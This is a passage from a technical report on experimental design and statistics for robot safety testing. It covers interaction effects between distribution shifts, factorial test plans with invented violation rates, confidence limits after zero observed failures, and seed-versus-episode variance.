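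Two changes that don't interact would do more damage together than either does alone, so a combined shift that is worse than any of its parts is not yet evidence of a harmful interaction. For Hopper, latency alone removes about two-thirds of the score and the dynamics change alone removes more, so the separate losses add up to over 130 per cent. The combined loss can't be much more than 100 per cent, because a robot that has already fallen over has little score left to lose. The interaction on this scale must therefore be favourable, which reflects the scale more than any strength in the robot.

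The ranking of sources also depends on how Chen and colleagues grouped the changes and how widely they varied them. In the Hopper scenario, "dynamics" covers four changes, while latency and action noise are one each. For the arm, joint damping alone can vary from 0.02 to 1,800 times its normal value. Halving those ranges might change which source ranks first.

The number of compound configurations suggests that no pairs of changes were tested. Hopper has three sources of change and the arm has four. Testing each source alone and then all of them together takes four configurations for Hopper and five for the arm, matching the nine in the library. If the nine are divided this way, nobody can tell whether latency or action noise worsens the effect of changed dynamics.

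Sometimes the changes in a combined test can't be separated at all. In one of Gu and colleagues' tasks for a four-legged robot, gravity and wind vary with the episode number i:

$$\text{gravity} = 14.715 + 4.905\,\sin(0.5\,i), \qquad \text{wind} = 1.0 + 0.2\,\sin(0.5\,i)$$

Wind and gravity follow the same wave, so they are always strongest at the same time. The tester therefore can't tell which one made the robot stumble, however many episodes the robot runs. To separate them, the tester needs some episodes with strong gravity and weak wind, and others with the reverse.

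### A drawer, opened safely or not

Two of the 17 methods, RAMU and SPiDR, learn under a cost constraint. SPiDR trains in many randomised versions of a task. It predicts an action's outcome in each version and raises the estimated cost when the predictions disagree, so the policy avoids actions whose consequences depend heavily on the exact physics.

Chen and colleagues tested the safe methods with a robot arm that opens a drawer. They changed one factor at a time (friction, mass, damping, motor settings or delay), moving it beyond the range used in training. Success rate alone did not distinguish DR-PPO from SPiDR-PPO, since both opened the drawer in 99.6 per cent of episodes. However, SPiDR-PPO stayed within the cost budget for its joint limits in 84 per cent of episodes, while DR-PPO never did.

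The result is weaker as evidence about shift, because DR-PPO has no cost constraint in its training objective. It might exceed the budget in every episode even under familiar conditions, simply because nothing taught it to spare its joints. The methods fit into a small grid:

| | Ordinary training conditions | Randomised training conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No cost constraint | PPO | DR-PPO |
| Cost constraint | not tested | SPiDR-PPO |

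RAMU-PPO comes closest to filling the empty cell, but it also has its own way of allowing for model errors. An ordinary constrained method such as PPO-Lagrangian would fill it. If PPO-Lagrangian also stayed within the budget in 84 per cent of episodes under altered conditions, the constraint would explain the result. A drop from 84 per cent in familiar conditions to 20 per cent in altered ones would instead show that SPiDR's extra caution is useful.

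In the same tests, the two humanoid robot policies with the highest returns kept the robot upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of the episodes with delayed commands. The returns and survival rates come from different sets of conditions, so they show that a good score in one test is a poor guide to safety in another.

### Eight cells

The missing cell in the drawer test suggests how to design an experiment for the three risks in this report's warehouse example. Each of three factors has two settings:

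- **Shift.** The floor is either the familiar rough concrete or a slippery surface that was absent from training.
- **Motion.** The carts either stand still or move.
- **Exploration noise.** The policy either carries out its preferred action or adds the random variation it used while learning.

Crossing the three factors gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. The same frozen policy runs in every cell, with the same starting positions and, where the carts move, the same cart routes. The policy must have trained on the rough floor with both still and moving carts. Otherwise the motion would be a second distribution shift, as in the paired scenes for the robot arm.

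Adding noise to a fully trained policy does not reproduce the mistakes of a partly trained one, so the tester can repeat the eight cells with a policy snapshot saved early in training, as in the test proposed for Safety Gym.

The following violation rates are invented:

| Floor | Carts | Noise | Episodes with a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | Still | Off | 2 |
| Slippery | Still | Off | 8 |
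| Rough | Moving | Off | 10 |
| Slippery | Moving | Off | 30 |
| Rough | Still | On | 5 |
| Slippery | Still | On | 13 |
| Rough | Moving | On | 16 |
| Slippery | Moving | On | 44 |

If the eight cells are the corners of a cube, the four with the noise off form one face. On that face, the slippery floor adds 6 percentage points to the baseline of 2, and moving carts add 8. Without an interaction, the two together would produce 2 + 6 + 8 = 16 per cent. The actual rate is 30, so the interaction is 14 points. As a formula, with R for the violation rate:

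$$I = R_{\text{both}} - R_{\text{shift}} - R_{\text{motion}} + R_{\text{neither}} = 30 - 8 - 10 + 2 = 14$$

The baseline comes back in at the end because subtracting both single rates removes it twice.

This matters when choosing a repair. Restoring the floor's grip would lower the rate by 20 points, from 30 to 10 per cent, and stopping the carts would lower it by 22 points, to 8 per cent. Doing both would lower it by 28 points, not 42, because either repair alone removes the 14 points that need both causes. If the second repair is expensive, it may not be worth doing.

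With the noise on, the interaction between the carts and the slippery floor is 44 − 13 − 16 + 5 = 20 points. This is 6 points larger than with the noise off, and that difference is the three-way interaction. In this example, random actions are most dangerous when the robot faces carts on a slippery floor, so the developer could switch the noise off there and keep it elsewhere.

An interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. In the cells without noise, the slippery floor multiplies the violation rate by 4 and motion multiplies it by 5. If the effects multiplied, the combined rate would be 2 × 4 × 5 = 40 per cent, so the actual 30 per cent would look like a favourable interaction. This calculation and the one using differences are both valid. Differences suit a tester who wants to know how many accidents a repair would prevent, but testers should choose the scale before seeing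 the results, because afterwards it's easy to pick whichever gives the more appealing result.

### No failures in 300 episodes

Safety tests often end with no violations, but that does not show that a policy's violation rate is zero. If a policy violates its safety condition in a share p of episodes, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent episodes is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.01 and n = 300, that is 4.9 per cent. A policy that fails once in 100 episodes on average would therefore still pass a 300-episode test about one time in 20.

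The usual 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Clean episodes | Upper limit for the true rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9 |
| 100 | 3.0 |
| 300 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 |

The first row shows the number of episodes that Chen and colleagues run per policy and condition. That many episodes are reasonable for comparing average returns, but far too few to establish that accidents are rare. One violation in 300 episodes would raise the limit from 1.0 to about 1.6 per cent.

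The episodes have to be independent. If a deterministic policy runs 300 times in a deterministic simulator from only ten starting positions, it repeats the same ten episodes. The test then has ten observations, and if none is a failure, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 26 per cent.

Measuring an interaction takes even more data because the estimate combines the uncertainty of four cells. With independent runs of 300 episodes per cell and the invented rates above, the 95 per cent margin is about 3.5 points for the effect of the slippery floor and about 7 points for the interaction. An interaction of 14 points would then be clearly distinguishable from chance. With 100 episodes per cell, the margin grows to about 12 points, and the same interaction would be barely distinguishable. Using the same starting positions in every cell usually helps, since an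 awkward start then affects all four rates.

Running 300 episodes in each of the eight cells requires 2,400 episodes. At 12 seconds per episode, the time limit in SEVI's USB task, that is eight hours of motion, plus resets. Lowering the upper limit from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would take 80 hours of motion.

### Five policies are not 300

A large number of episodes can also come from only a few policies. Suppose five training runs produce five policies, and each completes 60 episodes without a violation. Those 300 clean episodes are good evidence about the five policies taken together but weak evidence about the algorithm, because a sixth training run might produce a much worse policy. If all five policies are good, up to 45 per cent of training runs could still produce a bad one, by the same formula with n = 5.

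Let K be the number of policies and n the number of episodes for each. The variance of the overall average is then:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{K\,n}$$

Here σ with the subscript "seed" is the spread of true violation rates between policies, and σ with the subscript "episode" is the spread between episodes of one policy. Suppose the average rate is 10 per cent, which makes the spread between episodes about 30 points, and the policies differ by 6 points. Then:

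| Policies | Episodes for each | Total episodes | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 20 | 1,000 | 1.3 |

Running 100 times as many episodes with the same five policies removes only about a third of the error. Training 45 more policies removes two-thirds with a tenth as many episodes, but training usually takes most of the compute.

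In their analysis of average gains, Chen and colleagues correctly average the 20 episodes for each seed and then resample the seeds, so their intervals reflect differences between training runs. Treating all 100 episodes as independent would have made the intervals too narrow.

Whether variation between episodes or between training seeds matters more depends on the decision. A company that wants to install one frozen policy in 1,000 robots needs many episodes with that policy, and the results of other seeds are irrelevant to it. A researcher who recommends an algorithm to others needs many seeds, because each of them will train their own policy.

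### Failures that need two causes

Engineers who test complete systems sometimes object that separate tests miss the most important failures, because changes that are harmless alone can be disastrous together. A simple calculation shows that this objection has merit.

Suppose the delivery robot drives at 2 metres per second and a cart stops 2 metres ahead of it. On the rough floor it brakes at 2 metres per second each second. The slippery floor reduces this to 1.33, and a slow wireless link delays the braking by 0.4 seconds:

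| Condition | Stopping distance (m) | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | No |
| Slippery floor | 1.5 | No |
| Delay | 1.8 | No |
| Both | 2.3 | Yes |

The collision rate is zero in both single-change tests, however often the tester repeats them. With both changes, the robot hits the cart every time. The interaction is therefore 100 percentage points, and the tester could not detect it from the collision counts in the separate tests.

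With neither shift, the robot stops in 1.0 metre, which leaves a margin of 1 metre before the cart. The slippery floor adds 0.5 metres to the stopping distance and the delay adds 0.8, so each shift alone leaves a margin of 0.5 or 0.2 metres. Together they raise the stopping distance to 2.3 metres, and the robot hits the cart. The two effects add exactly, so there is no interaction in the stopping distance. An interaction appears only in the collision count, because it reduces each distance to a yes or no. A tester who had recorded the margins in the separate tests could have predicted the crash. Separate tests are therefore much more informative if they record margins as well as violations.

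Margins won't always add up. On a slippery floor the robot might start to skid, and a delayed correction could then turn a small skid into a spin. Testing the delay on a rough floor wouldn't reveal this, so some combined tests are necessary. I think this means that passing each test separately doesn't show that a robot is safe overall. Separate tests are still useful for finding causes, because with only the combined test, an engineer who saw a crash wouldn't know whether to change the tyres or the wireless link.

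A combined test can miss failures too, because changes may cancel out. A drone that is 10 per cent too heavy, with motors that deliver 10 per cent too much thrust, hovers as it did in training. It would pass the combined test but sink if someone replaced the motors with ones that deliver normal thrust.

Testing every combination of changes is rarely possible. If each of the six sources in RobustRLlib is either on or off, there are 64 combinations. If each can be off or set to one of four strengths, there are 15,625. A smaller plan is to run the unaltered task, the six single changes, the 15 pairs and the full combination, which makes 23 cells, or 6,900 episodes at 300 per cell. This would measure every interaction between two sources at the chosen strengths, but it would miss a failure that needs exactly three changes and disappears when a fourth is added.
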